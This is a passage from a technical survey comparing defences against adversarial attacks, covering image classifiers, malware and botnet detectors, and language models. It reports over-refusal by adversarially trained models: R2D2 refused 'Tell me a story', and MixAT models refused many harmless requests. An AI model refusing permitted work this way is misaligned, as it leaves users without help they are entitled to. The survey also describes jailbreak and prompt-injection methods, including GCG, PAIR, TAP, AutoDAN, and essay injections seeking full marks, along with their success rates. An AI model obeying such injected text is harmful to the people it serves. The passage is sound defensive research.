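| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier itself retrained on noisy images | 76.4 | 60.6 | 41.2 | 21.1 |
| Denoiser, true gradients | 71.8 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 11.9 |
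| Denoiser and autoencoder, true gradients | 76.0 | 59.1 | 38.5 | 18.2 |
| Denoiser, 192 random directions | 44.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, 20 random directions | 42.7 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, 192 random directions | 63.1 | 45.7 | 27.8 | 10.9 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, 192 numbers in turn | 72.2 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |

With the autoencoder, 20 queries per estimate gave better certified accuracy than 192 without it. The best query-trained version also beat the denoiser trained with true gradients but no autoencoder, probably because compression itself does some smoothing. A fairer comparison is with the autoencoder version trained on true gradients, which did only modestly better, by about four points at radius 0.25.

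However, the run takes about 5.8 billion queries if each of the 50,000 training images gets one estimate in each of the 600 training passes. One pass took 29 minutes on one GPU, so the whole run would take about 12 days. A pass took 1 minute when the denoiser was trained with true gradients. Zhang and colleagues could do this because they ran the classifier themselves and only treated it as a black box. At Clarifai's price, the same queries would cost almost $14 million. Salman and colleagues' denoiser, trained on other classifiers, reached 45% at radius 0.25 on the same type of network without any training queries to it. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the autoencoder, but a gain of ten points seems poor value for billions of paid queries.

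The classification results are all certificates, but Zhang and colleagues also searched for attacks on a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from incomplete measurements. A 40-round gradient search, limited to changes of norm 1, raised the unprotected network's error from 0.112 to 0.346. With the wrapper, the error rose only from 0.141 to 0.164.

Larger images need stronger compression. For STL-10, the autoencoder reduced each photograph from 27,648 values to 576. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 35.8%, compared with 21.5% for the direct method with 576 queries. For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the autoencoder reduced each image from 150,528 values to 1,152. Accuracy on clean images was 63.6%, compared with 89.3% for a denoiser trained with true gradients and no autoencoder. Most of the loss came from the compression, since the autoencoder trained with true gradients reached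 only 71.1%.

### DeepZero: adjusting one layer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepZero*, removed the autoencoder so that the classifier would receive the image at full quality. They first trained the denoiser to remove noise, without queries. They then scored its weights by their importance for further training and found that almost all the important ones were in the first and last layers. They used queries to train only the last layer. The defender changes one weight in that layer slightly, runs images through the denoiser and the classifier, and records how much the loss changes. The number of queries per estimate therefore depends on how many weights the defender adjusts, not on the size of the image.

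The comparison used the ten-class ImageNet subset and gave both query methods 1,152 queries per gradient estimate. The figures are again percentages.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denoiser, true gradients | 89.3 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 49.8 |
| ZO-AE-DS | 63.6 | 52.8 | 43.1 | 32.7 |
| DeepZero | 86.0 | 76.6 | 61.8 | 43.1 |

DeepZero recovered most of what the autoencoder had lost. It is unclear how much the queries contributed, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues give no result for the denoiser before the last layer was adjusted, and it may already have been good. Training ran for only 20 passes, but on the 38,472 images of the earlier experiment this still amounts to nearly 900 million queries. A defender paying for queries would want to know how well the denoiser works after the first training stage, which uses no queries.

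### Trained prompts and filters for language models

Small amounts of noise can be added to pixels but not to words, so these certificates don't apply to prompts. Defenders of language models have instead mostly trained wrappers around the model, using examples of attacks.

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a defensive prompt for a language model that grades essays, some of which contain hidden instructions from students asking for full marks. The prompt is a paragraph that instructs the model to look for such manipulation, and training changes only its wording. A language model reads the cases where the current prompt failed, comments on the errors, and rewrites the prompt. The attack prompts improve in the same way. In each of eight rounds, the attack gets eight steps of revision against the best defence so far, and the defence then gets eight steps against the best attack.

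Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, with 40 AI-written essays for training and 10 for choosing the best prompts. They don't report the total number of queries. Testing one new prompt per step on all 40 essays would take 5,120 gradings, and the true number is probably several times higher because the method keeps a pool of candidate prompts.

They tested the final prompt on 143 essays containing injections by real students, none of which they had used in training, and on 100 honest essays. It detected 84% of the injections, compared with 8% for the starting prompt and 64% for a prompt written by people. It also wrongly flagged 11% of the honest essays, compared with 1% for the starting prompt and 9% for the human-written one. When they trained the defence against a fixed set of attacks, it detected fewer of the students' injections, so training against a changing opponent evidently helped.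 The students had written their injections for an earlier grading system, and nobody searched for new attacks against the final prompt. It may detect fewer than 84% of the attacks such a search would find.

The prompt didn't always work on other models. With it, Gemini-2.5-flash detected 98% of the injections, but the smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite detected 39% and GPT-4.1-nano 15%. Repeating the training on Flash-Lite itself raised its detection rate to 89% after four rounds, but repeating it on GPT-4.1-nano raised that model's rate to only 34%. Querying the model that the prompt will protect was therefore well worthwhile for Flash-Lite, but GPT-4.1-nano was perhaps too weak to follow any such prompt.

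In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained two components to protect a chatbot from jailbreaks. A small classifier flags requests that look unsafe. A guard model with 4 billion parameters then replaces each flagged request with a summary of the task, a list of its risks and instructions for a safe answer, and the chatbot receives only this replacement. Another model scores the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8.5, the guard tries again with access to its failed attempts. Training compares the guard's attempts at the same request and makes the better ones more likely.

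The training attacks came from two methods, GCG and AutoDAN-turbo, each applied to 80 harmful requests on one small model, Qwen-7B-chat. With up to 15 attempts per attack and two passes through the data, the guard's training took at most about 4,800 replies from the victim, not counting the attack searches, or roughly a millionth of the queries in the CIFAR-10 run. The trainer evidently learns much more from a written reply with a score than from a single slope, although the resulting wrapper has no certificate.

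Li and colleagues also tested three attack methods left out of training. On Qwen-7B-chat, one attempt by the guard reduced the success rate of PAIR from 41.9% to 8.1%, TAP from 44.7% to 6.9%, and AutoDAN from 50.9% to 0.6%. The guard also worked on models it had never queried. On Gemini-3-flash, for example, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 30.6% to 6.3%. The chatbots remained almost as useful on ordinary requests. However, all of these attacks replayed prompts found against the undefended model.

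In a separate test, AutoDAN-turbo searched for attacks against the defended system, with up to 20 iterations per request. The defense reduced its success rate from 30.5% to 6.3% on Qwen-7B-chat, and from 38–45% to 6–11% on three other small models. But AutoDAN-turbo had supplied half of the training attacks, so this adaptive test did not use a new attack method. The limit of 20 iterations was also far below the 800 tries that Chen and colleagues allowed when testing SecPO. The paper does not test an unseen attack method that searches against the finished wrapper.

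The first classifier is an obvious target because any request it labels safe goes straight to the victim. It missed 14.7% of PAIR's prompts for Qwen-7B-chat and 15.3% of TAP's. After further training on TAP's prompts, it missed 1.3% of PAIR's and 0.9% of TAP's. Both attacks use a language model to reword requests, which probably explains why training on TAP's prompts helped so much against PAIR.

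### What wrappers and weight updates can each fix

The image experiments allow a direct comparison between wrapping a fixed classifier and retraining it, because the same certificate applies to both. A wrapper can clean up the input but cannot improve the classifier's ability to classify the result. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, Salman and colleagues' wrapper reached 31% certified accuracy, compared with 52% for a classifier trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the best query-trained wrapper reached 54.9% and the retrained classifier 60.6%.

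For agents, the comparison has to include whether the user's task gets done. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workspace, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. The table gives percentages for a model with 7 billion parameters. MELON is a wrapper that repeats each task with the user's instruction masked and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. PIGuard and TSGuard are trained detectors, while Meta-SecAlign and CoDeL update the model's weights.

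| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36.4 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| MELON | 8.5 | 27.3 | 17.0 |
| PIGuard | 17.0 | 64.0 | 32.2 |
| TSGuard | 8.3 | 58.3 | 45.8 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8 | 45.6 | 60.2 |
| CoDeL | 4.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |

TSGuard and MELON stop nearly as many attacks as Meta-SecAlign, but with them the agent finishes fewer of the attacked tasks. A detector that blocks a document containing an injection may also block information the user needs, whereas a retrained model can read the document and ignore the injected instruction. CoDeL leads partly because its training used tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark used in this comparison. Retraining can also reduce task completion, since Meta-SecAlign completed far fewer tasks than the undefended model when there was no attack.

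Both approaches were vulnerable to new wording. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 injections so that the harmful request looked like a natural part of the task. The success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard, and from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign. All three had apparently learned to detect injections partly by their style.

Updating a model's weights can nearly eliminate the effect of an attack. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent against attackers that revise their injections during a task. Attack success fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and safe completion of attacked tasks rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Before training, the same agent completed 77.9% of tasks when it wasn't attacked, so a filter that removed every injection and nothing else could in principle have done about as well. Such a filter is hard to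 build because it has to recognise a foreign instruction in any wording. The retrained agent also had help that query-based attack search doesn't provide, because its last training stage copied safe solutions from stronger models. This stage alone reduced attack success from 25.8% to 0.2%.

Wrappers work best when the defender can specify exactly what the output must not contain. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Across nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a known password, but it has no comparable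 test for dangerous advice or a payment the user didn't want.

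## Experiments with cheaper substitute examples

A defender can train either a wrapper or the model itself on substitute examples, which come from an attack that takes less work than the one the defender fears. The substitute attack might be a search that stops early or an edit that leaves a program unable to run. Substitute examples can take thousands of times less work to produce, but how much of the protection they preserve varies greatly by task.

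### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues made the same comparison on three tasks. For each task they chose a realistic attack, which produces examples that could exist in the real world, and an unrealistic attack, which needed less computation but produced examples that mostly could not. They trained separate models on equal numbers of each kind of example, then tested all the models against the realistic attack.

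The text experiments used two attacks. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. DeepWordBug takes less computation and changes single letters, for instance turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading program removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

The botnet detector uses network traffic statistics to look for hijacked computers. The more demanding attack, FENCE, changes related statistics together to keep them consistent. The substitute was PGD, the repeated gradient step that Mądry and colleagues used on images. PGD changes each statistic separately, and none of its examples described possible traffic.

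For malware, the compute-intensive attack was AIMED, which edits Windows program files by trial and error and runs each edited file in an isolated machine to check that it still works. The less intensive attack was again PGD, which changed only the features extracted from the file.

The table gives the seconds per example for each attack and the percentage of inputs that each model classified correctly under the costly attack.

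| Task | Costly attack | Cheap attack | No adversarial training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on costly examples |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | TextFooler, 0.7 | DeepWordBug, 0.15 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler, 0.7 | DeepWordBug, 0.15 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | TextFooler, 0.7 | DeepWordBug, 0.15 | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE, 0.95 | PGD, 0.12 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
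| Rbot botnet | FENCE, 0.95 | PGD, 0.12 | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE, 0.95 | PGD, 0.12 | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware files | AIMED, 45.3 | PGD, 0.002 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For botnets, training on impossible examples protected the detector as well as training on realistic ones, and it reduced ordinary detection performance less. On Virut traffic, a standard detection score (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing) fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after training on PGD's impossible examples and to 71.9 after training on FENCE's realistic ones. However, all the perfect scores are against a single attack.

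The substitute text examples gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that TextFooler's examples gave. This comparison favours TextFooler's examples because the test used the same attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested PWWS, another synonym attack, which neither model had trained on. Against PWWS, the substitutes gave between 36% and 56% of the improvement that TextFooler's examples gave.

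For malware, training on the quickly generated examples gave almost no protection. An intermediate attack, MoEvA2, follows known rules about file features but does not build a file. It took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED, and accuracy after training on its examples was 75.8%, slightly lower than before.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tried about four times as many DeepWordBug examples, but the models never reached the accuracy that TextFooler's examples had given. Generating four DeepWordBug examples at 0.15 seconds each takes nearly as long as generating one TextFooler example at 0.7 seconds, so DeepWordBug also gives less protection for about the same computing time. For malware, they raised the number of quickly generated examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and accuracy stayed flat. They conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. The flat accuracy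 is discouraging, but a fourfold increase is weak evidence for that conclusion when the difference in computing time between the malware attacks would allow a 22,650-fold increase.

Generating 100,000 AIMED examples at 45.3 seconds each would take 52 days on one machine, compared with 3 minutes and 20 seconds for PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that processing one file takes one to two minutes, which would raise the AIMED total to 69 to 139 days. The defender would have to repeat this for every new set of examples.

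### Direction, size and spread

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an input. The comparison uses the features for botnets and malware, and the model's internal representation of the sentence for text. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks move the same input in the same direction and 0 when the directions are at right angles. They measured size by what they call aggressiveness:

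$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert}{\lVert x-x^{nn}\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real input that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means that the attacked version is as far from the original as that neighbour is.

| Task | Cosine similarity of cheap and costly attacks | Size, cheap attack | Size, costly attack |
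|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware files | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware attacks stand out on both measures. AIMED moved files in a different direction from PGD and about 2,000 times as far. PGD altered nearly all of the 24,222 features, while AIMED altered only the same 266 each time. In the botnet case, by contrast, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

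Direction and size can't explain the text results, because the cheap attack matched the costly one on both and still gave only partial protection. Here Dyrmishi and colleagues point to spread. DeepWordBug's examples lay in dense clusters, while TextFooler's covered more of the boundary between the classes. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's dispersion score was 72% higher. (The score adds up distances and doesn't average them, so an attack with more successful examples gets a higher score even if they are no more scattered.)

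This account is plausible, but Dyrmishi and colleagues formed it after seeing the results, on only three tasks. It also doesn't specify how closely the sizes of the changes have to match. On two of the botnets, PGD's changes were about a quarter the size of FENCE's, yet the protection was complete. In the malware case, direction and size both differed, so either could explain the result. Still, before training on a substitute, a defender could generate 100 AIMED examples in only about 75 minutes and check whether the substitute moves the same files in a similar direction.

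### Weaker versions of the same attack

The defender can also train on the feared attack itself but run it for less time. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) does this to defend MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program, against three attacks. IPR replaces instructions with equivalent ones. Disp moves pieces of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Kreuk appends bytes to the end of the file. All three use the detector's gradients to choose their changes, so both attacker and defender need its weights. Most of the running time goes into editing a program without breaking it.

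In earlier work, an IPR attack took 4,424 seconds on average. At that rate, one pass through the training data, which has 55,000 batches with four attacked files in each, would take about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited each attack to between 1 and 10 rounds instead of 200, made the code up to 16 times faster, and split the work among more than 140 parallel workers. One training pass then took between one and ten days.

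They tested every model with fresh attacks of up to 200 rounds, which made them much stronger than the training attacks. Before training, Disp succeeded in 90% of cases. The table shows how far this success rate fell for each number of rounds used in training.

| Rounds in training | Seconds per example | Disp success after training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 28 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% |
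| 10 | 101 | 9% |

In the best case, Disp's success rate fell to 5%. One round gave most of the protection of ten with little more than a quarter of the computation, probably because the first rounds make the most effective changes. Training on attacks that enlarged the file by 1% gave almost as much protection against 5% enlargements as training on the 5% enlargements themselves.

Removing the guidance was much more harmful than shortening the search. When Lucas and colleagues trained on examples made with the same kinds of edits applied at random, Disp still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on guided examples with the same number of rounds. For Kreuk the figures were 79% and 30%, from a starting point of 84%. Random IPR edits gave no protection and took longer to make, at 478 seconds each compared with 132 for the guided version. Guided Disp and Kreuk examples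 took at most 20% longer than random ones. A defender who can only query the model would need queries to guide the edits, so the trade-off could be worse, but omitting guidance entirely seems to save too little to justify the lost protection.

Training on one attack gave some protection against others. Training on Disp reduced IPR's success from 26% to 15% and Kreuk's from 84% to 65%, although the defender had trained on neither. Training on IPR helped slightly against Disp, whose success fell to 76% in one case, but not against Kreuk. The protection roughly matches how similar the attacks are, since Disp and Kreuk both insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the detector.

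Disp succeeded 14% of the time against a model trained on all three attacks, IPR 13% and Kreuk 21%. Models trained only on Disp or IPR did better against those attacks (9% and 7%), but the model trained only on Kreuk did worse against Kreuk (30%). Lucas and colleagues also tested the combined model against other edits, such as renaming sections of the file. It detected 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector. However, the combined training lowered detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 91%, with the alarm threshold set so that one harmless program in a thousand triggers it.

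### Training on programs that don't run

Keeping the edited program working is the most computationally demanding requirement in these malware attacks. A training example doesn't need to work, because nobody will run it. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues tried an attack called Greedy, which replaces the bytes that most influence the detector with misleading values and leaves the program broken. Training on Greedy examples gave some protection against all three attacks, but ordinary detection fell from 96% to 86%.

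*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) improved it in four ways. Its method, GreedyBlock, puts the misleading bytes in one to five continuous blocks, as Disp and Kreuk do. During training it also randomly blanks out part of the input, so that the detector can't rely on a few bytes. Only one file in each batch is altered, instead of half of them, and training can run for up to three passes with smaller changes.

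| Training method | Success of the strongest attack | Malware detected without attack | Computing time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 96% | – |
| Greedy | 79% | 76% | 56 hours |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk together | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 258 hours |

The best GreedyBlock model was better than the best conventionally trained one on both measures and took about a sixteenth of the computing time. But Lucas and colleagues chose it from 375 models with different settings, using the same 100 malicious programs on which they report its score, so some of its lead may be luck. The 258 hours also exclude the time spent on the other models and the months it took to attack them all. To reduce the attack time, they built a predictor that estimates a model's robustness from measurements that need little computation, such as how smoothly its gradients vary. They report that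 it identifies the best model with 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

Similarity to the real attacks may again explain why these examples helped when the unrealistic malware examples of Dyrmishi and colleagues did not, though the detectors and attacks also differ. GreedyBlock imitates the blocks of misleading bytes in the real attacks, while PGD made tiny changes to features that AIMED mostly left unchanged. The blanking may also have helped, and the comparison of best models doesn't separate its effect from that of the GreedyBlock examples.

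### R2D2's stored pool

Language models have the same problem in a more severe form. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters against the token search GCG. A single GCG attack on such a model took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. Their method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them throughout training. At each update it does the following:

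1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each with five more GCG steps against the current model.
3. Train the model to refuse these eight prompts, and to answer ordinary requests as before.
4. Put the improved attacks back in the pool. After every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh starting points.

The run of 500 updates used 4,000 attacked prompts. Making them from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken 1,333 GPU-hours, but the whole run, including training, took 128. The method is a compromise between online and fixed-set training, since it reuses stored attacks that are somewhat out of date but briefly updates each one before training on it again.

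GCG succeeded in 5.9% of cases against the trained model, compared with about 31% against the two Llama 2 models that had previously resisted it best. The training improved robustness less against attacks unlike GCG, including the rewording attacks PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the training may need to include several different attacks.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered dangerous requests that began with "Could you please". Nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. Common tests of usefulness didn't reveal this because they present questions without the formatting that marks a chat.

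### Attacks on embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The attacker can only choose tokens, but a defender with the weights can change the embeddings directly, which brings back the small steps that gradients make easy for images. Xhonneux and colleagues used this for a method called CAT. For a harmful prompt $x$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$, each round changes the embeddings by

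$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla \log f(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\right)$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to the harmful reply and $\alpha$ is the step size. The change to each token's embedding may not exceed 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. After ten rounds, the model trains on the altered prompt, paired with a refusal. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A second version, CAPO, does without them and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

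The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, so an attacker couldn't send them. But training on them still protected models against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. CAT reduced the average success of these attacks on every model, although PAIR still often worked on two of them. Phi-3-mini, trained with CAPO, resisted every attack on the 40 test requests. CAPO gave no robustness without the embedding attack, so the attack was responsible for the protection.

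An embedding example takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, while an R2D2 example takes 2,570 passes, or 128.5 times as many. Xhonneux and colleagues put the ratio for the whole of training at 299, but they assume an R2D2 run with 2,000 updates and batches of 256, which is much larger than the one in HarmBench. With HarmBench's own settings, R2D2 makes about 10 million passes to refresh its attacks, around 19 times CAPO's total.

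Measured computing time also suggests a smaller saving. *MIXAT* (2025), which compares several such methods, reports 13 GPU-hours for training a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT, about a tenth of the 128 for R2D2. The comparison is not exact, since CAT updates only a small set of added weights. But once the attacks take little computing time, ordinary training accounts for most of the total, so speeding up the attacks further saves little.

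It is less certain whether CAT or R2D2 gives more protection. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. For the same two models, *MIXAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Chance could explain much of this disagreement, because three runs of PAIR against CAT in *MIXAT* succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the 40 requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG. Given their p-value of 0.0075, that correlation must come from about four models, so it is weak support for using resistance to one attack as a measure of resistance to the other.

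### Latent adversarial training and MixAT

Latent adversarial training makes the change deeper inside the model, in the numbers passed between its hidden layers. Xhonneux and colleagues describe an early version by Casper and colleagues as looking for any change that disrupts the correct output, whereas CAT aims for a particular harmful reply. These methods are fast, taking about an hour and a half on one H200 GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

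MixAT starts from the suspicion that embedding attacks stay too close to the original request. It first has a language model paraphrase the request, using one of 40 strategies of persuasion, and then runs the embedding attack on the paraphrase. In symbols, the attack space is

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases. In half of the training batches the embedding attack starts from a paraphrase, and in the other half from the plain request. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on paraphrases and embedding attacks separately.

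*MIXAT* reports how often at least one of several attacks works on a request, which is a much stricter test than an average success rate. The attacks include plain harmful requests, paraphrases, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GCG and jailbreaks written by people. The table lists this rate alongside the percentage of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answers. The figures for CAT and latent training are for models retrained with the public code.

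| Training | Zephyr-7B: some attack works | Zephyr-7B: harmless requests answered | Llama 3 8B: some attack works | Llama 3 8B: harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | 33.6 | – | – |
| CAT | 67.5 | 50.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 97.5 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| DualAT | 22.5 | 47.2 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
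| MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG examples | 7.5 | 56.4 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

Training on paraphrases and training on embedding attacks evidently fix different weaknesses. On Zephyr-7B, training on paraphrases alone reduced PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 15% but left GCG's at 55%. CAT held GCG to 12.5% but left PAIR at 55%. Each method alone leaves most requests open to at least one attack, while DualAT blocks most of them. Applying the embedding attack to the paraphrase helps further.

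MixAT also cost less than CAT on Zephyr-7B, about $11 compared with $20, because it trained for fewer steps. Adding GCG to a tenth of the examples raised the training time on one GPU from about 2 hours to 16. It reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 15% to 7.5%, or from six to three of the 40 requests tested.

MixAT's main drawback is that it makes models less useful. The Llama 3 model trained with it refused 60% of the harmless requests, and two larger Qwen models refused more than half. Zephyr-7B answered between 63% and 88% of them, depending only on the random seed used in training. A model can look safe partly because it refuses too much, so the low attack success rates overstate what MixAT has taught the models about harmful requests in particular.

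Latent adversarial training did worse in these tests than its advocates might expect. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to a published Llama 3 model trained with this method, and on 67.5% when the model was retrained with the public code. A second version of the method reduced the rate to 52.5% on Zephyr-7B, but the model's score on easy science questions fell from 81% to 32%, not far above guessing. The method may need more careful tuning than it received in these runs.

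### A negative result for prompt injection

Chen and colleagues tried embedding attacks on a model with 8 billion parameters before settling on the query search in SecPO. They added ten trainable embeddings to each planted instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Five or ten gradient steps on these embeddings then made the model more likely to follow the instruction. They tried both step counts with the embeddings in three different positions, for a total of six configurations.

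None of the six versions of embedding training protected better than training on fixed text templates: stored injections succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases after embedding training, compared with 1.8% after template training. Ten steps gave better protection than five in every position, but general ability fell. In the worst case, the score on a test of expert knowledge dropped from 46.7% to 25.9%.

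This is a fair reason to look elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about strong attacks. The test replayed six simple templates, and the text-trained model, Meta-SecAlign, had been trained on similar injections. It did well on this test but badly against adaptive search. Chen and colleagues don't report an adaptive search against the embedding-trained models, which might have resisted it better or worse.

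Training on embedding attacks may also be less effective at teaching a model to ignore injected instructions than at teaching it to refuse harmful requests. A model can learn to resist jailbreaks by refusing certain subjects, and small changes to the embeddings don't change the subject. An injected instruction is often harmless in itself, and the model must ignore it only because of where it appears. Embedding changes may teach the model little about where an instruction appears, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

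### When the defender has no weights

Embedding attacks, latent attacks, GCG and GreedyBlock all need the model's weights. A company that owns its model can use any of them, even if it fears attackers who can only send queries, but a defender who rents access can't use them on the rented model. This defender also can't make altered embeddings on their own model and send them to the rented one, because the service accepts only text and the two models generally use different embeddings. To use these attacks, the defender has to run them on another model, keep the results that exist as text, and train a wrapper on those.

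In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data that included adversarial images made in advance on several other networks. They wanted to keep each classifier from learning to resist only the weak one-step attacks computed on itself. The trained classifiers resisted attacks transferred from networks not used in training, but attackers later strengthened transferred attacks and reduced the classifiers' accuracy again.

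The malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested examples made on a different model. Their detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which has no gradients for PGD to use. They therefore ran PGD on a neural network trained for the same task and trained the forest on the resulting examples. The forest's accuracy under AIMED rose by only 0.58 percentage points. PGD's changes were so unlike AIMED's that examples made on the forest itself might not have helped much either.

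*MIXAT* tests an easier case, in which the substitute examples come from the same model before training. Generating all of them in advance roughly doubled the share of requests vulnerable to at least one attack, to 25% on Zephyr-7B and 52.5% on Llama 3. Both figures are well below CAT's, so the outdated examples still helped.

The same paper measures how well attacks made on versions of Zephyr-7B work on versions of Llama 3. Against the undefended Llama 3, plain harmful requests succeeded 25% of the time. Adding GCG suffixes made on Llama 3 itself raised the success rate to 47.5%, but suffixes made on the undefended Zephyr left it at 25%. A defender who ran GCG on Zephyr to get training examples for Llama 3 would have spent 20 minutes per example on prompts no more effective than the plain requests.

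Rewordings transferred better between models with similar training. Against the Llama 3 model trained with CAT, TAP's attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time when made on the undefended Zephyr and 47.5% of the time when made on a Zephyr trained with CAT. Attacks made on the Llama 3 model itself succeeded 50% of the time. Suya and colleagues' image attacks showed the same pattern. A defender who has to make examples on a substitute model should therefore probably choose one that has already had some adversarial training, preferably of the same kind as the victim's.

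An example's success rate against the victim is only a rough guide to its value in training. Training on Chen and colleagues' injections, which were found by querying one model, also protected a larger model from another family. Those injections were readable text from a long search, and none of the weight-based methods produces quite the same thing. For a defender without the victim's weights, paraphrases may be the best cheap substitute, since they need no access to the victim and a language model can write enough of them for a training run for less than a dollar. Training on paraphrases alone reduced TAP's success from 85% to 5% on Zephyr-7B, but only from 87.5% to 80% on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

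## Guarantees from theory when attacks come from an oracle

An experiment measures how well a trained model resists the attacks that someone tried. Learning theorists also want a proof that the model resists every allowed attack, and a limit on how many attacks the defender has to see first. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) looks for such proofs when the defender doesn't know the attack space, which could be as vague as all images that look the same to a person. The defender has ordinary labelled examples and an attack oracle, an idealised procedure that finds attacks on request.

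### Robust risk and the perfect oracle

Let $\mathcal{U}(x)$ be the set of altered versions of an input $x$ that the attacker may use, and let a predictor $h$ be a rule that gives every input one of two labels. The robust risk of $h$ is

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y]\right]$$

Robust risk is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed version gets the wrong label. It equals the success rate of an attacker who always finds such a version when one exists. If a malware filter labels 100 files correctly, but 30 of them have an allowed edit that makes the filter wrong, its robust risk on the 100 files is 30%, even if each of the 30 has only one such edit among billions.

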